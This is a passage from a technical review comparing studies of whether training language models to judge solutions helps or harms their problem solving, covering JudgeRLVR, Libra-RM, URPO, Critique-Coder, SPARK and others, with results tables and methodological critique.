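Duo and colleagues suggest that the two tasks interfere when a model practises both in the same stage. A simpler explanation may be that the mixture contained too little judging. If the first stage was equally long in both versions, the mixture contained only half as much judging. Since judging seems to have produced most of the gains outside mathematics, halving it could be enough to lose them. Adding problem solving without reducing the amount of judging would distinguish the two explanations.

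The experiment also can't show whether mixed data protects solving better than judging data alone. Only the mixture model had a second, solving stage, which may explain the 3.8-point difference in mathematics between it and the judging-only model. Duo and colleagues didn't test any model right after training on the mixture, and they don't report how accurately any of their models judge.

### Two more verdict-only experiments

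Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models to judge their own solutions. At each step, the current model solved a batch of mathematics problems, a program marked the answers, and the model was rewarded only for predicting the marks. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and dropped any problem the model never solved. The table compares this training with an equally long run of ordinary RLVR on problem solving, with results averaged over six mathematics tests.

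| Model | Accuracy, solving only | Accuracy, judging only | Tokens, solving only | Tokens, judging only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Judging practice was therefore about as good for problem solving as solving practice. But the comparison leaves out the untrained models, so both kinds of training could have helped, done nothing or hurt. A separate test of the 1.5B model includes the untrained version. It scored the model's most common answer out of many attempts at each problem on four of the mathematics tests. The average was 23.1% before training, 23.4% after solving practice and 25.1% after judging practice. At this size, judging practice helped and solving practice barely did, so matching solving practice is weak evidence of a benefit. The two larger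 models have no such comparison.

Chen and colleagues found evidence at 7B that the shorter solutions are not a sign of skipped reasoning. They gave the model partial solutions with deliberate mistakes and had it continue. After practising judging, it recovered from the mistakes much more often than the untrained model or the one that had practised solving.

An experiment with a vision-language model is better controlled. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 40,000 pairs of answers to questions about images. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the verdict and one tenth on the format, which required the model to reason before answering. They trained a second version on the format reward alone, to measure the format's effect, and a third by supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs, with judgments written by GPT.

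| Tests | Starting model | Starting model, told to reason first | RL on format only | RL on verdicts | SFT on written judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General image questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning about images | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 71.7 |
| Reasoning about video | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 48.4 |
| Judging | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 62.0 |

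Learning the format explains part of the improvement in reasoning, but training on verdicts added a further 1.5 to 3.7 points in every group of solving tests. With the same pairs, SFT lowered two of the four solving averages and barely improved judging (last column). This matches findings on other tasks, where reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than imitation.

The model's problem solving and judging improved together for about 200 steps. Problem solving peaked near step 350 and then began to decline, which Wang and colleagues suggest was due to overfitting. A developer who trained for longer might have concluded that judging data harms problem solving, so training length matters when comparing experiments.

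Both groups also tried mixing judging with solving practice, and neither found that it helped. All three of Chen and colleagues' models scored 0.6 to 1.2 points lower on mathematics after mixed training than after training on judging alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, mixed training gave a score 0.9 points lower on general tests and a judging average of 64.9, compared with 68.1 for judging alone. The differences in solving are small and come from single runs. Still, where judging data doesn't weaken solving, there is no loss for solving practice to prevent, and it may replace useful judging examples.

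### Rewards for broken reasoning

A verdict-only reward can reinforce nonsensical reasoning as well as shortcuts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ProofVerifier*, when they trained models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to label mathematical proofs as correct or incorrect. The smallest started from the same model as Euston. In one example, the judge repeatedly switched between printing "True" and "False", listed vague complaints about the proof's steps, and then correctly rejected it. A verdict-only reward would give this response full credit because the final label was right.

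An occasional odd judgment does little harm unless training reinforces it. On a balanced set, even a guess is right half the time, so some odd judgments earn a reward and become more likely. In the failed runs that Yang and colleagues examined, severe breakdown often followed within 5 to 10 steps of the first visible signs.

They added a fluency check to stop this. A second language model checks each judgment for repetition, loops, irrelevant remarks and abrupt conclusions, but doesn't check the mathematics. If it finds a problem, the judgment earns no reward, even if its verdict is correct. In a sample of the training, the check flagged only 0.6% to 2.0% of judgments. With this check and a change to how the algorithm weights long and short judgments, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps, and the 8B model's judging accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8%.

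The change in weighting addressed a related failure. Standard GRPO gives every judgment about the same total influence, so each token in a short judgment counts for more. Early in training, the judges tended to accept proofs with a brief comment, and these short acceptances were strongly reinforced whenever they were right. The reasoning shrank to almost nothing, while the reward showed no sign of a problem. DAPO's weighting counts every token equally, which instead encouraged the judges to ramble. Yang and colleagues used a weighted average of the two weightings.

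They did not test whether their models could still solve problems, so there is no direct evidence that a model whose judgments break down also gets worse at solving problems. But a model that has learned to write in loops would probably do so on other tasks too. Their published settings were much more cautious than Euston's, with a KL penalty 50 times as strong and a learning rate one tenth as high. If the failed runs also used these settings, a stronger penalty would not have been enough to prevent the pilot's collapse.

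### Why the results differ

Euston's recipe and the judging stage of JudgeRLVR differ in many ways at once.

| | Euston | JudgeRLVR, judging stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8B, trained to reason by imitation | 30B, trained to reason by imitation |
| What it judges | A statement from a research paper | A written solution to a problem |
| Right and wrong examples | Equal numbers | Equal numbers |
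| Examples per step | 32 | 256 |
| Steps | 189 | 145 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000003 |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | None stated |
| Length limit in training | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |

The balance of right and wrong examples was the same, so it can't explain the difference. The KL penalty is also an unlikely cause, because Euston did worse with a weak penalty, while Duo and colleagues mention none. Size may matter, but the much smaller models that Chen and colleagues trained show no sign of a collapse like the pilot's. Both starting models had already learned long reasoning from examples, although the quality of that training may have differed.

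The most promising explanation is the difference in what the models had to judge. Checking a solution to a competition problem is good practice for solving one, but a bare statement from a research paper has no steps to follow, and proving or refuting it is often beyond an 8B model. Only 47.6% of the verdicts Euston's starting model gave were correct, so at first the rewards were close to random and could reinforce almost any kind of reasoning. Duo and colleagues don't report their model's judging accuracy, but a model that solves 86% of AIME 2024 can presumably recognise many wrong solutions.

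One result counts against this explanation. Before training, the 1.5B model in Chen and colleagues' experiment got only 46% of its verdicts on another model's solutions right, yet its problem solving still improved. Perhaps random early rewards do little harm when the problems are within the model's reach, as they were in this experiment.

Cheng and colleagues' training setup could have made random rewards more harmful. Each of Euston's updates averaged over an eighth as many examples and used a higher learning rate, so chance affected each step more. Separately, the shorter length limit could explain why Euston gives more wrong answers on AIME, but not why the pilot's replies became longer.

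Nobody has varied any of these factors while holding the rest constant. The pilot and Euston had the same starting model, algorithm and kind of data, yet their AIME scores differ by 25 points, more than any two models in JudgeRLVR. Until someone repeats both recipes several times, chance remains a serious explanation for at least part of that gap.

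## Adding reasoning problems to both training stages: Libra-RM

In the reinforcement learning experiments where judging practice did no harm, adding solving practice brought little benefit. *LIBRA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Libra-RM, a judge built at Meituan to supply rewards for mathematics problems that have no reference answer. Without a reference answer to check solutions against, such a judge should depend more than most on its own ability to solve the problem. Its developers added solving practice to both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that adding it in the supervised stage made the judge slightly more accurate.

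### Turning problems into judgments

The recipe starts with mathematics problems that have reference answers. A language model writes solutions to each problem, and a strong reasoning model compares their final answers with the reference and labels each solution correct or incorrect. A simple program can fail to recognise that "1 + √19 and 1 − √19" means the same as "1 ± √19". Each new judging problem combines a mathematics problem, one solution and a grading prompt, and its answer is the solution's label.

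Zhou and colleagues built Libra Bench, a test for judges, in the same way. It contains 3,740 solutions, half of them correct, by five reasoning models. The judge sees only the final write-up, not the reasoning trace. The problems come from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the hardest level of MATH-500. The paper gives a total of 204 problems, but the three groups it lists (30, 30 and 134) add up to 194. The overall score is the average of the three groups' scores, so the 60 AIME problems account for two thirds of it.

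One problem in the test is to find the sum of the squares of a list of positive integers. The list adds up to 30, its only mode is 9, and its median is a whole number that isn't in the list. The correct list is 5, 7, 9, 9, so the answer is 236. The solution under review uses a list with a median of 4.5, includes an acknowledgment that this breaks the whole-number rule, and gives 208 as the answer. A judge can therefore reject it without finding the right list, but wouldn't have that help with a solution containing an unnoticed algebra error.

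The grading prompt steers the judge towards solving the problem in any case. Its instructions are to write an answer first, then compare the solution with it, correct any mistakes and give a score from 0 to 4. A cut-off at 2 turns the score into "correct" or "incorrect".

### Four kinds of training data

Zhou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, as Yu and colleagues did for RISE-Judge. For the supervised stage, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the target outputs, in four subsets:

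- Scoring examples ask whether one solution is correct. Zhou and colleagues kept DeepSeek-R1's judgment only if its verdict matched the label.
- Ranking examples ask which of two answers is better. They come from existing preference data, and the judgment had to agree with the recorded preference.
- Reasoning examples contain only a problem, and DeepSeek-R1's solution had to reach the reference answer.
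- General examples are ordinary requests without a checkable answer. Zhou and colleagues kept these replies unfiltered, because filtering them would have required another reward model.

They released two judges. Libra-RM-32B-MATH specialises in marking mathematics, and Libra-RM-32B also compares answers to general requests.

| Subset | Supervised examples | Reinforcement learning problems | Libra-RM-32B-MATH | Libra-RM-32B |
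|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 38,917 | 16,874 | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking | 25,706 | 22,060 | No | Yes |
| Reasoning | 186,731 | 14,591 | Yes | Yes |
| General | 26,232 | None | No | Yes |

Solving practice therefore makes up 83% of the supervised examples for the mathematics judge and 46% of its reinforcement learning problems. For Libra-RM-32B, non-judging data makes up 77% of the first stage and 27% of the second. Non-judging data made up only about a fifth of the training data for CompassJudger-1 and RISE-Judge, and it was general data.

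With these proportions, the supervised stage looks more like training a problem solver that also learns to judge. Zhou and colleagues' base model had not yet learned to reason at length, so the solving data was useful for building new skills as well as preserving existing ones.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own outputs and earns

$$r(x,y) = \text{correct}(y) - \max\left(0,\ \frac{|y| - 16{,}384}{16{,}384}\right)$$

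where correct(y) is 1 if the final answer or verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and |y| is the length in tokens, up to a maximum of 32,768. A right output of 24,576 tokens earns 0.5, and a wrong one of that length earns −0.5. In Euston's training, by contrast, overlong judgments earned nothing.

Judging and solving use the same reward. GRPO compares the eight outputs for a problem only with one another, so both tasks can share a batch even if rewards are much higher for one of them. The KL weight of 0.001 is the same as Euston's, but each step covers eight times as many problems and the learning rate is a fifth as high. Accuracy on Libra Bench levelled off after 400 to 500 steps, or three to four passes through the mathematics judge's data.

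The finished mathematics judge scored 81.7 on Libra Bench, and the general judge scored 80.0. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote their supervised training text, scored 78.8. When Zhou and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and applied reinforcement learning to the base model, the resulting judge scored 68.9.

### The effect on judging

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model with and without the non-judging data to find out what that data contributed. Adding reasoning data raised the Libra Bench score from 76.2 to 77.1, and adding general data raised the RewardBench score from 89.3 to 90.7. They conclude that improving a model's ability to answer questions also makes it a better judge.

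However, both tests measure judging. The paper and its appendices don't report how well any version of the judge solves problems, so the results can't show whether the added data protected that ability. Zhou and colleagues also didn't vary the mixture in the reinforcement learning stage, so they have no evidence of what the 14,591 solving problems contributed there.

The AIME scores in the paper are for models other than the judge. In one experiment, the mathematics judge labelled solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which was then trained on those labels with DPO. The reasoning model's AIME 2025 score rose from 39.2% to 43.3%. This shows that the judge's verdicts are useful for training, but not that the judge itself can solve AIME problems.

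Adding data gives a model more examples to learn from, which would make a direct comparison unfair, so Zhou and colleagues upsampled the training data in each group, repeating examples to even out the totals. They don't give the resulting sizes. If they repeated the 38,917 scoring examples until they matched the size of the full mathematics mixture, the judging-only model was trained on each one about 17 times over three passes, and the mixed model three times.

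Repeating the judging examples equalises the amount of training but not its variety. The judging-only model may have started to memorise its judgments, which would lower its score and make the solving data look more useful than it is. But the mixed model would have had only about a sixth as much judging practice as the judging-only model and still judged at least as well. For a developer who has run out of new judging examples, worked solutions seem to be at least as good a use of training time as more repeats.

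### How large is 0.9 points?

The gain on Libra Bench is about 34 of the 3,740 solutions. Suppose that exactly one of the two versions of the judge gives the right verdict on 15% of the solutions. If the solutions were independent, the standard error of the difference, or its typical variation by chance, would be 0.6 percentage points.

The solutions aren't independent, because each AIME problem supplies 40 of them on average. A judge that misunderstands a problem will probably misjudge many of its solutions. If the differences between the two versions had a correlation of just 0.05 within each problem, the standard error would rise to 1.0 points, slightly more than the gain.

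The gain looks equally small when measured in problems. A judge that guesses will judge about 20 of the 40 solutions to an AIME problem correctly, while one that can solve the problem might judge nearly all of them correctly. Learning to solve two more AIME problems could therefore raise the overall score by about 1.1 points.

Repeating the training on the same data would also change the score somewhat, and Zhou and colleagues report no error ranges. Their result makes it unlikely that the solving data seriously harmed judging, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. The 1.4-point gain on RewardBench is larger, but it also lacks an error range.

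### Did the judge get better at solving?

Worked solutions should help if a judge solves the problem and compares answers, because such a judge improves when it becomes a better solver. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models judges that have no reference answer this way, except where something simpler is enough, such as checking the answer's units.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments with prompts support part of this account. They tested Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with no special judge training, with their own prompt and with one from DeepSeek-GRM. It scored 78.1 with their prompt and 71.8 with DeepSeek-GRM's. Nearly all the improvement came from rejecting more of the wrong solutions, 68% instead of 56%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that writing an answer first makes the judge less likely to be misled by the solution it reads. But the prompts also differ in other ways, and GPT-4.1 did no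 better with theirs.

Even with this prompt, the judges are lenient, as Lin and colleagues found untrained judges to be. Libra-RM-32B-MATH accepts 89% of right solutions and 25% of wrong ones. The second figure is higher than we would expect if the judge only compared solutions with its own answers. Reading a wrong solution evidently sometimes leads the judge to accept it, whereas *Competence, Not Accuracy* assumes that the judge reaches its answer independently of the one it is grading.

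A comparison with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also suggests that Libra-RM learned more than mathematics. That model started from the same base as Libra-RM and learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but was not built as a judge. It scored 73.7 on Libra Bench.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 90% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 67% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | 89% | 75% |

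Libra-RM's advantage comes entirely from rejecting more wrong solutions. If it were mainly better at solving problems, it should also accept more correct ones. It seems to have learned to check more carefully for mistakes, probably from its judging data. However, this comparison covers the full training recipe, so the 0.9 points gained from adding reasoning data could have a different cause.

### Explaining the gain

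If the gain is real, the solutions may have preserved mathematical skill that training on judgments alone would have damaged. They may instead have taught the model new mathematics, which seems more likely given 186,731 solutions from a much stronger model. It is also possible that their content hardly mattered and they helped because they replaced repeated examples with new ones.

Testing the base model, the judging-only version and the mixed version on the same problems would help show whether training on solutions preserved skill or added it. If the judging-only version solved fewer problems than the base model and the mixed version did not, the solutions preserved skill. If the judging-only version matched the base model and the mixed version beat both, the solutions added skill. The base model would need worked examples in its prompt, since it might otherwise lose points for the format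 of its answers.

Testing whether more varied training data explains the improvement in judging requires a different control, in which new judging examples replace the solutions one for one. If judging improved just as much, solving practice would have no special value. An easier check would be to add general data instead of reasoning data and test on Libra Bench. Requests for essays or advice are unlikely to improve a judge's algebra, so an equal gain would suggest that variety was the cause.

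It would also help to know whether the judge solves more problems or makes better use of the solutions it finds. *S2J* (2025) measures how often a judge gives the wrong verdict on a problem it can solve. Call this rate g, let s be the share of problems the judge solves, and let h be its accuracy on the rest. Its overall judging accuracy is then

$$A = s(1-g) + (1-s)h$$

With s = 0.70, g = 0.15 and h = 0.60, accuracy is 77.5%. If the other values stayed the same, the judge could gain 0.9 points either by solving another 3.6% of the problems or by lowering g by 1.3 percentage points. Libra Bench scores alone can't distinguish these cases, but the mathematics judge is prompted to write its own answer before each verdict. Comparing those answers with the reference answers would give a rough estimate of s, although the judge has already seen someone else's solution when it writes them.

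The second kind of improvement is possible in practice. *S2J* rewards a judge both for solving the problem during its judgment and for reaching the right verdict. Removing either reward made the method less effective at reducing wrong verdicts on problems the judge could solve. Libra-RM instead has the model practise solving on separate problems, with no solution to judge.

### Other tests of the same idea

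An earlier experiment supports the direction of Libra-RM's result. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. They added correct solutions through a second term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{judgments}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{correct solutions})$$

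Setting λ to zero gives a judge trained only on judgments. Adding solutions made judges more accurate on grade-school mathematics and two word puzzles (sorting words and joining their last letters). It helped both the judges that answered immediately and those that first wrote out a check of each step. Too much weight on solutions lowered judging accuracy, and a λ of 1/4 worked well for mathematics. These results come from a different laboratory, with other models and tasks, and are better evidence for the effect than Libra-RM's 0.9 points.

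Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues also measured how well models solved problems, which Zhou and colleagues did not. They compared models trained on solutions alone with models trained on solutions and written judgments. The models trained on both were more likely to find a right answer in a given number of attempts, and the improvement was larger on the word puzzles than in mathematics. The judgments therefore didn't harm solving when the training data also contained solutions. The researchers didn't test a model trained only on judgments, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to solving when the training data contains no solutions.

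Mixed training has helped judging less in other models. Zhang and colleagues found that adding general data hardly affected CompassJudger-2's judging. Practice at solving problems made LLaVA-Critic-R1 a worse judge. Solving data may help a judge mainly when it teaches skills the model lacks. Libra-RM's base model could learn a great deal from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, whereas CompassJudger-2 started from a trained assistant and LLaVA-Critic-R1 practised on its own attempts.

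If so, the case for adding solving problems is weaker in Libra-RM's second stage than in its first. By then the model has studied 186,731 solutions, and each further solving problem takes up training that could have gone to judging problems. A direct test would repeat the second stage without its 14,591 solving problems, once with new judging problems in their place and once with no replacement, then measure both judging and solving.

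## Training one model to judge and to solve

Libra-RM was trained to solve problems so that it would become a better judge. Other developers want one model that does both well, usually so that it can grade its own answers during training without a separate reward model. If learning to judge interferes with learning to solve, such a model should solve fewer problems than one trained only to solve them, and if it helps, the model should solve more.

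*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a model wrote several answers to each request, scored them, learned to prefer those it had scored highest, and repeated the cycle. The aim was to make the model better at following instructions, and according to *URPO*, its judging did not improve alongside that ability. We can learn little from this about mathematics or programming.

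In *Generative Verifiers*, from the same year, training on judgments as well as worked solutions did improve solving, perhaps because the judgments contained correct calculations. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a correct solution to refer to when it wrote the mathematics judgments, and their trained judge corrects faulty steps as it goes. In one example, a solution overlooks that two streaming services cost $10 each, and the judge writes out the right calculation, $20 × 0.8 = $16. A model that learns to write such judgments also practises arithmetic, using examples written by a larger model. The later experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, which doesn't provide such examples.

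### How URPO works

URPO trains a single model with GRPO on batches that mix three kinds of example:

- For a reasoning problem in mathematics or programming, the model writes eight solutions, and a program rewards the correct ones.
- For a preference ranking, the model receives a question with two or more answers whose order of quality is known. It writes eight judgments, each of which scores every answer, and the reward depends on how well the scores match the known order.
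- For an open instruction, which has no checkable answer, the model writes eight replies. It then reads all eight in one prompt and scores them, and these scores become the rewards.

The first 100 steps leave out open instructions, so that the model learns to judge before its own scores count. There is no KL penalty.

The ranking reward is Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings. For N answers,

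$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

where s_i is the model's score for answer i, and g_i is its true standing, with higher values for better answers. Each pair of answers adds 1 if the model puts them in the right order, −1 if it reverses them, and 0 if it gives them the same score.

Suppose the question about the divisors of 72 has three answers: A is 12 with an explanation, B is 12 without one, and C is 6. The true order is A, B, C. There are three pairs, and the fraction in front of the sum is 1/3.

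| Scores for A, B, C | A against B | A against C | B against C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 8, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 7, 8, 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 8, 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 2, 6, 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the model ranks two answers, the reward can only be 1, 0 or −1, much like the reward for a right or wrong verdict. Under GRPO, a group of judgments that all earn the same reward provides no training signal. Longer rankings allow partial credit, so this happens less often.

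Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores, but the rewards for open instructions also depend on the distances between them. Suppose the model scores three replies 9, 8 and 1. GRPO then gives the middle reply an advantage of +0.56, so training reinforces it. If the scores were 9, 5 and 1, the middle reply's advantage would be 0. The order is the same in both cases, so the ranking reward can't train the model to space its scores correctly.

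### URPO against a separate reward model

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO on reasoning problems and open instructions, starting from four different points. In the GRPO runs, a separate generative reward model, frozen during training, scored the replies to the open instructions. The reasoning average covers six mathematics tests: GSM8K, MATH-500, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o grades replies to open requests.

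| Starting model | Reasoning, separate reward model | Reasoning, URPO | AlpacaEval, separate reward model | AlpacaEval, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 32.66 | 35.66 | 42.24 | 44.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 31.64 | 31.83 | 39.38 | 42.36 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.75 | 39.57 | 36.77 | 39.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 26.42 | 27.43 | 36.15 | 41.49 |

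Lu and colleagues emphasise the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Base (first row). On the two AIME exams, the model trained with URPO got 79 of 480 attempts right, compared with 58 for the baseline. In the conference version of *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that practice at judging answers improved the model's reasoning.

In the other three rows, reasoning scores differ by +0.2, −0.2 and +1.0 points, which gives that idea little support. But AlpacaEval scores rose by 2.5 to 5.3 points in every row. That makes sense because URPO changes how replies to open instructions are rewarded, and any effect on mathematics is indirect.

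Even the 3-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of judging data on problem solving, because URPO differs from the baseline in two ways. It trains on preference rankings, and it rewards open-ended replies with scores from a judge that keeps changing. The choice of judge alone can affect mathematics scores. When Lu and colleagues replaced the baseline's generative reward model with a scalar one, its reasoning average fell from 32.7 to 32.1.

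### URPO's data proportions

Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on different proportions of preference rankings, reasoning problems and open instructions. The table combines their results for solving and judging. The AIME and HMMT scores are averages over two years, and dashes mark scores missing from their tables.

| Preference : reasoning : instructions | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | HMMT | Reasoning average | RewardBench |
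|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.6 | 82.7 | 59.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| 1:0:0 (the separate reward model) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 83.55 |
| 0:1:1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 62.39 |
| 1:0:1 | 43.1 | 72.6 | 66.8 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 1:1:0 | 31.4 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 14.4 | 4.8 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| 2:1:0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 85.31 |
| 1:2:1 | 42.6 | 91.3 | 77.2 | 15.4 | 5.6 | 35.09 | – |
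| 1:1:1 | 44.8 | 92.0 | 77.4 | 16.5 | 5.8 | 35.66 | – |
| 2:1:1 | 42.9 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.87 | – |
| 3:1:1 | 42.1 | 92.7 | 78.2 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 35.77 | – |

URPO's two best-known scores come from different models. The model trained on the 1:1:1 mixture has the reasoning average of 35.66, while the RewardBench score of 85.15 comes from the model trained on the 1:1:0 mixture, which has no open instructions. The 1:1:0 model is nearly as good at mathematics, but its AlpacaEval score is 10 points below the untrained base model's, so training on problems evidently didn't preserve its ability to handle ordinary requests.

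The 1:1:0 mixture is also the simplest combination of judging and solving in the table. It raised the reasoning average by 10 points, but measuring how much of that gain came from the judging data would require a model trained on reasoning problems alone. Comparing 0:1:1 with 1:1:1 would give an approximate answer. Lu and colleagues trained both, but report only a judging score for 0:1:1. Even with a reasoning score, the comparison would be flawed, because the 0:1:1 model is a poor judge and had to grade its own open-ended replies.

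The last three rows offer indirect evidence. From 1:1:1 to 3:1:1, the share of reasoning problems falls from a third to a fifth, while the reasoning average stays between 34.9 and 35.8. If the runs were equally long, the 3:1:1 model was trained on 40% fewer reasoning problems than the 1:1:1 model and did no worse, which would be unlikely if judging and solving competed strongly. However, the 1:2:1 model had more reasoning training than any of these three and was no better. Additional reasoning problems may have stopped helping, in which case replacing them with almost anything would have been harmless.

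The 1:0:1 model was trained without any reasoning problems. Compared with the base model, it lost 10 points on the school problems of GSM8K but gained 7 on MATH-500 and 10 on AIME. It probably didn't lose mathematical skill, since it improved on the harder tests. Its answers to the easy questions may have been in a format that the grading program couldn't read, though Lu and colleagues don't examine this.

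They also conclude that skill in reasoning carries over to judging, because the 1:1:0 model beats the separate reward model on RewardBench, 85.15 to 83.55. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the 1:1:0 model scored lower than the reward model, 84.9 to 86.8. Its advantage comes from difficult chat questions, where it scored 73.7 to the reward model's 63.8. The 1:0:1 model, trained without any reasoning problems, also reached 84.70 overall, so open instructions helped judging nearly as much.

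### Replacing solving practice with judging

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a much better test of how learning to judge affects solving. It started from about 23,000 programming problems with test cases. To turn a problem into a judging example, the researchers had another model write a program, ran the tests, and labelled the program correct if it passed more than 80% of them. Qwen3-4B, the model being trained, then earned a reward for the right verdict. The other model solved only 32% of the problems, compared with 44% for Qwen3-4B, so the judging examples didn't give Qwen3-4B solutions from a stronger programmer.

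Ruan and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so every judging example replaced a solving one. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on five programming tests.

| Share of judging examples | EvalPlus | BigCodeBench, full | BigCodeBench, hard | Aider-Polyglot | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.2 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| 0% | 84.9 | 40.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 |
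| 20% | 86.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| 50% | 86.5 | 42.4 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 85.2 | 41.6 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 56.6 | 44.5 |

The model trained with 20% judging beat the one trained only on solving by 1.5 points, although it was trained on a fifth fewer problems. This is the best evidence so far that training on judging can improve solving. The result also held for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 51.5 with 20% judging, 49.8 with solving alone and 48.0 before training. On four kinds of logic puzzle that neither version was trained on, the 4B model scored 52.8 with judging and 48.8 without.

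One weakness is that Ruan and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, one of the five tests, to choose which checkpoint to keep. Leaving it out reduces the 4B model's lead from 1.5 to 1.2 points, so this choice explains little of the gain. Chance could explain more, since each row of the table appears to be a single run.

The average score falls as the share of judging data rises from 20% to 100%. Ruan and colleagues think this is because too much judging data biases a model towards assessing programs instead of writing them. But the model trained only on judging scored just 0.3 points below the untrained one, and it gained as much on LiveCodeBench as the model trained only on solving. It did worse mainly on the hard part of BigCodeBench, by about five problems. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the lack of solving practice, with little from harm caused by judging.

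Ruan and colleagues suggest that practice at judging helps a model check its reasoning while it works, but doesn't make it a reliable critic of finished programs. They had the 4B model write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, judge every program 64 times, and submit the one it approved most often. This did no better than writing and submitting just one.

### Judging a model's own solutions

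In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) built the judging tasks from the model's own answers. After the model solves a batch of problems and a program marks its answers, the model is trained to judge whether one of those answers is correct or which of two is better. The full method adds a third task, correcting a wrong answer. They compared the full method with simpler kinds of GRPO training on a vision-language model and a text model.

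| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judging | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| Solving only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| Solving and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Full SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

Training on both solving and judging beat training on either one alone, for both models and on both abilities. In mathematics, the combined training beat solving alone by 1.3 points for the vision-language model and 1.4 for the text model, close to Critique-Coder's 1.5. However, Liu and colleagues don't state the proportions of solving and judging, so the combined version may have had more training.

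Training only on judging also raised the vision-language model's mathematics score by 4.6 points, about three quarters of the gain from training on solving problems. It barely changed the text model's average mathematics score and made that model worse at judging, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

Full SPARK's larger lead is harder to interpret. Its score for the vision-language model appears to include an extra step at test time, in which the model checks its answer and revises it if needed. Giving the solving-only model the same step raised its score from 55.2 to 56.6, which reduces SPARK's lead from 3.6 points to 2.2. For the text model, about 70% of the improvement over the untrained version comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small competition tests on which SPARK solved roughly eight more problems.

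### The case for interference

Batjargal and Tomuro (October 2026) tried a similar method on programming in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* and got the opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 short Python problems. One version learned only to solve problems, through GRPO. For the other, they followed each GRPO update with supervised fine-tuning on examples made from the model's own programs, where it had to choose the better of two programs or repair one that had failed its tests. In both versions, they trained only an adapter, a set of added weights that makes up about 1% of the model.

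| After five rounds | Solving only | Solving, comparing and repairing |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming, untrained score 79.6%) | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| New problems of the kind used in training (untrained score 63.4%) | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average length of training solutions, in tokens | About 180 | 95 |

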